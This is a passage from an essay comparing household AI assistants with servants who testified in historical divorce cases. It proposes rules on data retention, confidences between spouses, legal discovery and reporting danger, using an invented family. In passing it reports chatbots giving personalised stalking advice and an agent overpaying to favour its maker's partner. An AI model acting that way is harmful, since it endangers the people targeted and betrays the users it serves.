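These are good objections to the advertisements, but they have less force against a comparison with the servants in court records, who were often tired, resentful or frightened, and whose employers plainly did not control everything they said. That comparison applies to what servants and AI systems can reveal, but not to what they suffer. Roman officials tortured slaves to find out what they had seen, and Ann Cradock was miserable when the duchess sent her to Yorkshire, whereas copying a chat log does nothing comparable to the software.

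### Comparing a maid with a machine

Servants lived in the house, but an employer could send them out of the room. When Thomas Jefferson wanted a frank conversation, he sometimes did without them. He invited no more than four people and put a dumbwaiter, a small set of shelves on casters, beside each of them, according to Monticello's *Dinner Is Served*. In a passage that Researching Food History (2024) reprints, his friend Margaret Bayard Smith wrote that he blamed much domestic and public discord on "mute but not inattentive listeners" who repeated dinner-table talk inaccurately. Those who served Jefferson were enslaved, as CASTAC's *Dumbwaiters and Smartphones* (2019) points out.

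The dumbwaiter kept table talk private because it replaced a servant who could overhear it. A smart speaker on the same table could pick up that talk again. If it records only after its wake word, as it should, it will record much less than a footman would have overheard, so its constant presence is less dangerous than his. An always-on camera is more dangerous than a footman because it does not go on errands or fall asleep, as Ramonee did in the Cunliffes' bungalow.

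People also forget that a device is there. Lingel and Crawford call the human secretary a "forgotten witness" and suggest that people give AI assistants information partly because they stop noticing them. A maid's footsteps could remind people that she was nearby. Hamill's advice to make devices unseen and unheard would remove that kind of reminder, and people would then say things near a smart speaker that they would have kept from a maid. The surprise of having been overheard is probably worse today than it would have been in a medieval household, where masters and servants shared the same rooms. Ochs, in *The DataEconomy@Home*, traces the expectation of a home closed to outside listeners to a separation that began in upper-class houses in the early seventeenth century.

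*Dependence on whoever pays* is more dangerous with AI for the spouse who doesn't hold the account, because the one who does might only need to open an app to get information. A husband could threaten a maid's wages, but he still had to persuade her to talk, and she might lie to him or warn his wife. Mr Brown went as far as filling his house with new servants and taking one of them to the theatre.

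Memory makes a similar difference. Krajewski compares servants to search engines because they gathered information, combined it and passed it on, but nobody could search a servant's memory. Cunliffe's men went looking for Ramonee in Patna and never found her. A company's records stay in one place, and a lawyer can search several years of them in an afternoon, though they may contain mistakes. One advantage of records is that a company can delete them, whereas no employer could make a maid forget what she had seen.

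It is harder to say how an AI system's understanding affects its discretion. A modern system could have transcribed and translated the night-time talk that Ramonee couldn't follow, and the transcript might have ruined Louisa Cunliffe or cleared her. AI systems can also piece together scattered facts, but they are worse than a sensible maid at noticing that a mother-in-law is prying. Haywood advised maids who couldn't tell which facts mattered to repeat nothing, but an assistant that followed her rule could not manage the family calendar. For now, casual disclosure is probably more dangerous with AI systems, because they can work out secrets that they don't reliably keep.

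The most reassuring difference for families is in motive. Lizzie McCabe wanted to get even with her mistress, and Thomas Whitehead needed money. A household assistant has no wages to worry about and no old quarrel with the wife, so there is much less danger that it will invent an affair out of spite or sell its memoirs. It discloses things mostly because its makers trained it to answer whoever is asking. Such disclosures are less malicious than a servant's but harder to predict, since an employer could often guess which servants disliked her.

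CASTAC asks whether a machine can *refuse*, given that people call a human who won't follow orders disobedient but call such a machine broken. Chatbots have since made the question less strange, because they can turn down a request and say why. But a chatbot's refusal protects a secret less well than a servant's did. When a maid would not talk, her master usually learned nothing from her, because the secret was only in her head. A husband whose chatbot won't tell him what his wife has been asking may still be able to read her questions in the chat history.

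Finally, a maid who talked could lose her reference, and nobody can punish software in that way. Fear of dismissal therefore won't lead an AI system to shade its evidence, which removes one of the judges' main reasons for distrusting servants. A husband with the password may still be able to delete something, however. Outside court, fear kept many servants quiet, and the nearest substitute is the company's fear for its reputation. This sometimes works, as when Apple and Google stopped having contractors listen to recordings after a public outcry in 2019. But an outcry requires many angry customers, so it is unlikely to help one woman whose speaker has told her dinner guests about a clinic appointment.

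### Domestic workers and their employers' devices

Human servants still exist, and some now work under AI cameras. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), He, Lei and colleagues interviewed eighteen domestic workers in the UK, including nannies. All were worried about smart cameras in their employers' homes. One live-in nanny had found cameras in her bedroom. She also described an employer who slapped a colleague after seeing her on camera using her phone. When the employer demanded the nanny's own phone, she handed it over immediately.

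The workers distinguished between a camera that only records and one that also interprets what it records. Some cameras could detect a baby crying, and workers feared that employers would use the alerts to measure how fast they responded. Stepping out of the frame briefly might look like laziness. One woman said the camera seemed to be watching "what kind of person I am, not just what I do".

The worker had also discovered that a speaker still stored the previous worker's name. "If her name is still stored, what about mine?" she asked. In the old divorce cases, servants left knowing the family's secrets, but here the family still has information about the worker after she leaves.

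Some employers asked workers to check what the children, mostly aged six to twelve, had been saying to the smart speaker. This made the nanny an informer, and she could expect some of the blame if she missed something. Migrant workers found it especially hard to refuse. Several feared that if they complained about surveillance they would lose their job or visa, or that an agency would blacklist them, which is a modern version of a servant losing her "character", or reference.

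Many workers also saw some use in the cameras, because footage could show that they had done their work properly or settle a disagreement between a nanny and a child about what had happened. Grace Allenson would have welcomed a recording of her husband on the stairs. But the employer normally holds the footage, and He and colleagues warn that employers can pick out the clips that suit them. If a nanny saw her employer hit his wife, he might hold the only recording of the assault, as well as several months of footage of the nanny to use against her.

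He and colleagues want devices to show clearly when they are recording or analysing, through signals that workers can understand without the app and employers can't easily tamper with. That contradicts Hamill's advice to keep devices unseen and unheard. Hamill's rule suits the owner, who already knows where the device is, but everyone else in the house is better off with a device that is easy to notice.

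The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers recruited through Facebook groups and university mailing lists and accepted only people who regularly used AI devices both at work and at home. They also did not interview employers or inspect the devices. The workers' accounts are still valuable because employers wrote much of the earlier evidence about servants.

### Diaries, cameras, lawyers and friends

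For a chatbot that only one person uses, a diary is often a better comparison. People write to it to sort out their thoughts, and a husband who reads his wife's chats is more like someone who forces open her desk than someone who questions her maid. The word "secretary" connects the servant and the desk. Lingel and Crawford note that it originally meant a person entrusted with secrets, and by the eighteenth century also meant a writing desk with secure storage. The diary comparison explains why reading someone's chats feels like an intrusion even though she told no other person. It also fits the way courts treat typed messages as the writer's own words. But unlike a diary, a chatbot replies, and it can write a summary of its user for the company to keep.

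A *security camera* is the better model for people who never speak to the system, such as a cleaner or a dinner guest. This comparison draws attention to where the device points and who can watch the footage. One worker in the interviews complained about a camera and got her employer to move it from the bedroom to the living room, which did more for her privacy than discretion could have. The comparison works less well once the camera's software labels a baby as crying or a nanny as slow, because those labels can be wrong.

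The comparison with lawyers, which supporters of an AI privilege already use, best explains why people confide in a chatbot to get help. It also shows a problem with shared assistants. A lawyer would normally refuse to act for both spouses in a contested divorce, but a family assistant may help the wife plan her week and also help her husband find out her plans.

Another model is the *family friend*, who hears confidences from both sides and has to decide what to pass on. Margaret Redmaine was a friend of both Allensons, and a friend of the Codringtons revealed what Helen had confessed. This model best explains why telling is sometimes kind, for instance when one spouse is in danger. Some users, particularly older ones, describe voice assistants as companions. But a friend has usually known the family for years, and neither spouse can look up what the other told her, as they might by logging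 in to an assistant.

Users don't seem to stick to one comparison either. *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (2025) reports that people thought of voice systems differently depending on what they were using them for, and that "assistant" was not the closest fit for any of the uses tested. The same woman might treat a chatbot as a diary one night and as a lawyer the next morning. The servant comparison is most useful for systems that a whole household shares, where several people with unequal power can be overheard by the same system and only one of them controls it. It fits that situation better than the other four comparisons do.

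### What the court files leave out

The evidence about servants is seriously biased because it comes largely from failed marriages, and servants who noticed an affair but never mentioned it left no depositions. The separation cases that reached the Court of Arches averaged about four a year. Lower courts heard others, but all these cases together involved a tiny share of the households that kept servants.

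Each case involved a second round of selection, because a husband's lawyers called the maid who had seen something and left out the one who would have praised his wife. The files therefore can't show how often servants betrayed their employers. They are much better at showing how it happened, for example how a husband found his witnesses and what he paid them.

Evidence from outside the courts helps only a little. Jefferson's dumbwaiters show that one host distrusted his servants, but they don't show how common such distrust was, because a host who trusted his servants would have had no reason to buy them. Thackeray's silent servant may have kept every secret for twenty years or repeated them all in the kitchen, and the silence doesn't show which.

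Anyone who wants to teach discretion to an AI system would find it most useful to know how a good maid put off a nosy visitor without making the visitor suspicious, but when a maid did this well, nobody had a reason to write it down. People who test AI systems can count the times a system keeps a secret as well as the times it doesn't, because they invent the secret themselves.

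## Which rules of discretion does the comparison support?

The history of servants' testimony gives reasonable support to six rules for an embedded AI:

1. Keep little.
2. Do not carry one person's confidences to another.
3. Owe discretion to everyone in the home, not only the account holder.
4. Refuse to spy on one spouse for the other.
5. Answer lawful demands truthfully and narrowly, without destroying evidence.
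6. Treat serious danger as an exception.

Some of these rules have to guide the model, the AI that writes the answers. Others depend on how the company builds the product or on what the law requires.

An invented American family illustrates how the rules would work. Paul and Karen are close to separating. They have a fifteen-year-old daughter, Beth, and a cleaner, Denise, who comes on Tuesdays and Fridays. Paul pays for an AI assistant that runs a kitchen speaker and a front-door camera, and the family can also message it from their phones. In one week, Paul asks it who visited on Tuesday, Karen asks it to forget a conversation, Paul's lawyer demands six months of logs, and Beth tells it that her father hit her.

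### Keeping little

Caesar Hawkins, the Duchess of Kingston's surgeon, usually got rid of papers that others ought not to find, so the House of Lords could question him only about what he remembered. A household assistant could do much the same by discarding kitchen audio once it has answered a request, and door footage after a few days. In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins argues that companies should keep chats only briefly by default. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) call for an American privacy law limiting AI agents to the data they need to carry out the user's instruction.

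Grace Allenson would have had good reason to object to an assistant that deleted its recordings every week. She needed proof that her husband had thrown her down the stairs, and the deletions would have protected him. A frightened wife may not know until much later which night's recording she needs. The best answer is to let each person save her own conversations for as long as she likes, somewhere the account holder can't open. This won't help a wife who never thinks to save anything, but a complete archive would be riskier for most families, because whoever controls the account can search it most easily, and in a violent marriage that may well be the husband.

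This is mainly a rule for the company, since the model does not control what the servers store. The company could also encrypt chats so its staff can't read them. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a court generally can't make a provider produce what the provider can't access, though the court may still get a copy from the user's device. For Karen, the copy on the device is the bigger worry, because Paul can pick up the tablet.

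On Wednesday night Karen asks the assistant what it costs to rent a flat nearby and how judges decide where children live. Then she asks it to forget the conversation. She might want the assistant to hide the chat from Paul, to stop using it in later answers, or she might want the company to delete it. The assistant can safely do the first two immediately.

Deletion is harder because in America the duty to keep relevant evidence can begin before anyone files for divorce, once a spouse reasonably expects a case. The assistant can't judge whether Karen has reached that point. It could tell her that it has removed the chat from the family's view and that, if she expects to go to court, she should ask a lawyer before erasing it permanently. It should never tell her that a conversation is gone when the company still has a copy.

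One way to check this answer is to imagine that Paul had asked the assistant to delete a chat about how to move savings into his brother's name. Karen would want that chat kept. An assistant that deleted her chat but kept his would be taking her side, and it knows far too little about the marriage to do that.

### Passing things on within the family

A servant who privately told one spouse about the other could wreck a marriage. According to Register and colleagues, AI agents reduce privacy both by acquiring information about people and by making it available to others. Storing little information reduces the first danger, and a rule against telling one person what another has confided deals with the second.

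Discretion is difficult here because families share an assistant so that it will pass things on. For example, Karen wants Paul to know that she can't collect Beth on Thursday. The *GateMem* household tests showed that access labels don't solve this problem.

The assistant can usually give Paul the fact he needs and leave out the reason. "Karen can't collect Beth on Thursday" is enough for him to change his plans, and he doesn't need to know that she is viewing a flat. If the assistant isn't sure, it can ask Karen what to say. Being asked ten times a day would irritate her, so the company should let her mark whole subjects, such as school runs, as shared.

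The company can do more by keeping a separate memory for each person. If the model never receives Karen's chats while it is talking to Paul, it can't reveal them to him. The model still has to use judgment about shared information, such as the family calendar, so this rule applies to both the model and the company.

### Does the assistant work for Paul?

Mr Brown's wife nearly lost her marriage because of his paid witnesses. Her case is the main historical reason for a home AI to owe discretion to everyone in the home, not only to the person who pays for it.

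Many legal scholars treat the problem as one of loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at the higher price because the agent's maker has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want legislation to impose such a duty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. The software itself could not sensibly bear the duty, because it is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that might influence the agent and avoid steering users towards their own products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's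 consent before some high-stakes actions. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense.

These are good remedies for a conflict between a company and its customer, but they offer less clear guidance when two customers conflict. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape an AI agent's behaviour, so the agent has no single party to be loyal to. A shared home adds several users who may want opposite things.

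Buying the assistant doesn't entitle Paul to Karen's secrets, just as paying the telephone bill doesn't entitle a man to listen to his wife's calls, though Paul could reasonably find it strange that a product keeps secrets from its buyer. Loyalty, which concerns whose goals the assistant advances, is also different from discretion, which concerns whose secrets it keeps. The assistant can help Paul plan his week, argue with his insurer and find a good lawyer without telling him anything about Karen, and it can help Karen in the same way. It doesn't have to help Denise with her work, but it should be discreet about what it overhears her say on the phone.

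The limit on how companies use data could protect Karen if lawmakers applied it to each person separately, because the company could then use her questions only to carry out her own instructions. It would not cover Denise, who has never given the assistant any instructions, so she would need general privacy law to protect her.

*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* offers another way to protect the family members who don't pay for the assistant. Marks argues there that a company can owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality because of how its system presents itself and the trust it cultivates. If the assistant talks to Beth like a sympathetic friend, the company might owe her those duties even though her father pays the bill. This seems fair, since the company designed the assistant to be friendly.

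A model can follow a written instruction to be discreet about everyone, but the company has a commercial reason to please the subscriber. The law probably has to counter that incentive. Kolt (2026) warns that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on AI agents that act very quickly and in ways nobody can interpret. Legislators should therefore place the duty of discretion on the company, which can be fined if it fails, unlike the AI agent.

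### Who visited on Tuesday?

The front-door camera recorded two people on Tuesday. Denise arrived at nine, and at eleven a friend came to help Karen look for flats. Paul asks the assistant who visited.

In the 1890s, a husband who wanted to know who visited his wife had to hire a detective or win over a housemaid, and in *Brown v. Brown* the evidence the husband got that way was worthless. Paul only has to ask the assistant. Under the rule against spying, the assistant should not give him a list of his wife's visitors.

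If the assistant says "I can't tell you that" only when somebody has come, Paul will know that somebody came. Haywood's advice to plead ignorance would avoid this, but it would be a lie, and people need to believe the assistant when it tells them the back door is locked. The company could instead have the assistant give the same refusal to anyone who asks about another adult's visitors, even when nobody has come. Paul would then learn nothing from the refusal. The family would need this setting from the beginning, because turning it on during a quarrel would also be a clue.

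Paul would still have good uses for the camera. The assistant can tell him whether anyone tried to force the door or whether his parcel arrived. It can confirm that Denise came, since he employs her, but it shouldn't work out how long she sat down for.

A harder objection is that Paul may have a decent reason for asking. Suppose he has heard that Karen is seeing a man with a conviction for violence, and he wants to know whether this man has been near Beth. He can ask Karen, raise it with a judge or child protection, or call the police if the danger is immediate. Each of these is slower than asking the assistant. But a jealous husband could tell the assistant the same story, and it could not tell the two men apart.

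Models don't always refuse such requests. Live Science's *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls*, by a co-author of a research report on the subject, describes chatbots that gave personalised advice on stalking. A model's refusal also achieves little if Paul can open the camera app and watch Tuesday's footage himself. The company would have to limit how far back he can look, or at least show every adult in the home who has viewed which footage. Laws against wiretapping and stalking already forbid the worst of this behaviour, though they were not written for voice assistants.

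Karen should still be free to record Paul if he threatens her, where the law allows it. She would be recording something he did to her, and she wouldn't need to follow him around to do it.

If the assistant refuses, Paul can still ask Denise on Friday. She may have met the friend in the hall, and she needs the work. The rule can't keep Karen's visitors secret, but it means Paul has to ask a person, who may decide not to help him.

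### Six months of logs

Lord Mansfield's distinction between volunteering a secret and disclosing it to a court suits an AI company well, because the company can keep a family's records private until someone with legal authority asks for them.

Paul's lawyer has asked for everything the assistant has stored about Karen in the last six months. Supporters of full confidentiality would refuse the request, while supporters of ordinary evidence law would hand over whatever is relevant.

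The case for confidentiality is strongest for people who can't afford a lawyer. Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, describe low-income people who face eviction, deportation or separation from their families without adequate legal help and increasingly turn to chatbots for advice. The courts in *Heppner* and *Warner* disagreed about whether existing law protects such chats. Vyas (2026), in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, argues that when people represent themselves in court, the law should protect their chats about the case as work product, including the AI's replies.

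Robbins answers that a private diary can be just as intimate but has no privilege. Judges can protect chats as they protect diaries, by reading them in private and issuing protective orders. A privilege would also encourage people to shield awkward material from court by typing it into a chatbot.

Ifrah Law's *AI Conversations Feel Private* summarises John Henry Wigmore's test for a new privilege, which requires, among other things, that the communications began in confidence and that the relationship depends on that confidence. A legal question typed in private might pass this test, but an order for dishwasher tablets shouted across the kitchen would not.

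The history favors ordinary evidence law over full confidentiality, with an exception protecting chats in which someone is preparing a legal case. Full confidentiality for household AI would hide any threats Paul had typed, much as a servants' privilege would have protected violent husbands. However, Karen may confide less in the assistant if she knows a judge might read her words. If the assistant keeps few records, she has less reason to hold back, because most of what she said in the spring would no longer exist.

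Even under ordinary evidence law, six months of all the records is far too much. If Paul and Karen disagree about money and about where Beth will live, the lawyer should get the records on those subjects. Karen's lawyer can withhold the questions Karen asked while preparing for the case, and a judge can read the disputed pages privately. Denise's phone calls have nothing to do with the divorce, so the lawyer shouldn't receive them. He should get the original records, not the assistant's summaries.

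The model should have almost no part in handling legal requests, because a kitchen speaker can't verify a court order that someone reads aloud to it. If Paul says his lawyer told him the model has to tell him everything, it should answer that legal requests go to Karen or to the company. It must not alter or delete records to help either spouse. The company's lawyers and the court should handle the rest.

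### A daughter who says her father hit her

Haywood's exceptions to silence did not cover violent masters, and the Allenson case shows what a wife could lose if servants kept quiet about the violence. An exception for serious danger would correct this omission, but it is the hardest of the six rules to get right.

On Thursday night Beth types that her dad hit her and that she doesn't want to be at home. The case for a duty to report is easy to see, because she is a child, she may have told nobody else, and a teacher who heard the same thing would normally have to report it.

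The best-known legal model concerns therapists. Lior (2026) recounts the case behind it in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They alerted the campus police, who let him go after he promised to stay away from her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. By Lior's count, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, and another 17 permit it.

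Lior favours a narrow version of the duty for AI companies, limited to cases that their systems have already flagged as dangerous. She thinks this is easier to justify than the duty was for therapists, because AI companies promise less confidentiality. A court may now test the idea, because British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for not telling police about the Tumbler Ridge killer's account. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that nobody had yet applied this duty to an AI company.

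KevinMD's *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) objects that a therapist's duty to report comes with other obligations, such as acting in the patient's best interest and obtaining informed consent. These help make it safe to confide in a therapist, and a chatbot has none of them. If lawmakers gave AI companies only the duty to report, Beth would run the risks of confiding in a professional without most of the protection.

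### The harm from false reports

False alarms are a serious problem because so many people use these systems. Suppose a million teenagers use an assistant and 1,000 of them describe real abuse in a given month. A detector that caught 90 per cent of those cases and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the other teenagers would produce 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about one alert in twelve would be right. Fortune (2026) warns that companies might suspend people's accounts or pass their information to the authorities because of misread signals.

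Human reviewers can remove many of these errors, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals prevented harm and how many sent officers to the homes of people who were only writing fiction.

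In 2024, American child protection agencies received over four million referrals, took up about half of them, and identified 532,228 children as victims, according to CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026). An unconfirmed report may still be true, since abuse is hard to prove. But every extra report takes time a caseworker might have spent on another child, and an investigation can frighten even a family that has done nothing wrong.

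Reporting can also stop people from asking for help. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* cites American studies in which people who knew about a duty to report were less likely to disclose abuse or suicidal thoughts. An Australian review, *Domestic and Family Violence Affecting Children and Young People*, found that some pregnant girls avoided medical care after violence at home because they feared a report to child protection. It also describes children who reported the abuse themselves and asked to leave their parents' care, so some children did want the authorities to act.

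Research on adult victims of partner violence is similarly mixed. In *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar (2025) describe an American survey through a domestic violence hotline in which about 200 people had been the subject of a mandatory report. Some 63 per cent of them said the report had made things worse. In their own Norwegian study, 64 per cent of 39 people who had been the subject of a report said they were better off overall, though many also described harms, such as continuing threats from the partner.

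The studies recruited people in different ways, and those people dealt with different police and social services. Consent may also matter. In the Norwegian study, 33 of the 39 had agreed to at least one report, and 18 had experienced one without their consent. These numbers are too small to show whether consent matters, but they are a reason to involve the victim wherever possible.

Norwegian law also has a useful rule that anyone who thinks severe or persistent partner violence is likely must either report it or prevent it by other means. The duty is to act effectively, and calling the police is only one way to do that.

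### What should the assistant do for Beth?

The assistant should take Beth seriously without deciding whether her account is true. It can ask whether she is hurt and whether she feels safe tonight. It can tell her how to reach emergency services, a child abuse helpline or a teacher she trusts, and explain that the teacher will probably have to report what she says. It could also help her work out how to tell her mother. It shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because the company's staff might read the chat, and Beth ought to know that before she says more.

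Whether anyone else should act depends on facts the assistant doesn't have yet. American parents can legally smack their children within limits, and "hit" can mean anything from a slap on the arm to a blow that breaks a jaw. If Beth describes an injury, repeated beatings or a threat about what will happen tonight, a trained reviewer should see the chat quickly and be able to contact the police or child protection. The model should not contact them itself, for the reasons Anthropic gives in its constitution. Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off as in the Tumbler Ridge case, and is harder here because some children play down what has happened to them.

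The company must not alert Paul. CWLA reports that parents made up 76 per cent of the perpetrators of child maltreatment in 2024, so an automatic message to a parent is a poor response to a report of abuse at home. Some proposed laws would make the problem worse. The CHATBOT Act, an American bill, would require companies to alert parents when a teenager tries to get around parental controls, according to the digital rights group EFF. If Beth tried to get around the controls to write privately about her father, Paul might receive the alert.

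Under this rule, the model has to respond well at any hour, the company has to employ enough reviewers, and legislators have to decide which dangers count and protect people who report them honestly. Legislators should also be careful about liability. Lior warns that a broad duty could tempt companies to stop looking for danger so they can claim they didn't know about it, though she expects courts to reject that excuse.

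### When the rules conflict

Danger is harder to detect when a company keeps few records. A single message from Beth may mean little, and a company that deletes chats after a month would miss the pattern in five messages sent over three months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* finds the same tension in laws that require chatbots to detect suicidal users. A reasonable compromise is to keep a conversation longer only after a reviewer has judged it serious, and to let Beth save it herself, though some patterns will still go unnoticed.

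Karen would want to know that Paul had hit their daughter, but telling her would break Beth's confidence. Ordinarily, Beth should decide whether to tell her. If the danger is serious, a reviewer might consider telling Karen, but he would be guessing that she is safe to tell. She might confront Paul that night, or might already know and have done nothing. Child protection staff can at least ask some questions before deciding whether to tell her.

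People can also abuse the exception. Paul might tell the assistant that Karen is suicidal and that he needs to know where she has gone. This could be true, so the assistant can't ignore it. It can offer to call the emergency services, who could check on Karen and help her if she is in danger, without telling Paul where she is.

The hardest conflict comes when Paul's lawyer receives the logs. Beth's message is relevant to where she should live, and a truthful answer to a properly worded demand would include it. But Paul would then read what his daughter wrote about him, perhaps while she was still living in his house. If the company or Karen's lawyer quietly left the message out, they would be hiding evidence from the court, and the judge might send Beth to live with a man who beats her.

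The message should therefore go to the judge first. Many American family courts can appoint someone to represent a child's interests, and that person could talk to Beth and make sure she was safe before either parent saw the message. Paul would eventually have to learn what Beth had written, because he is entitled to answer the accusation.
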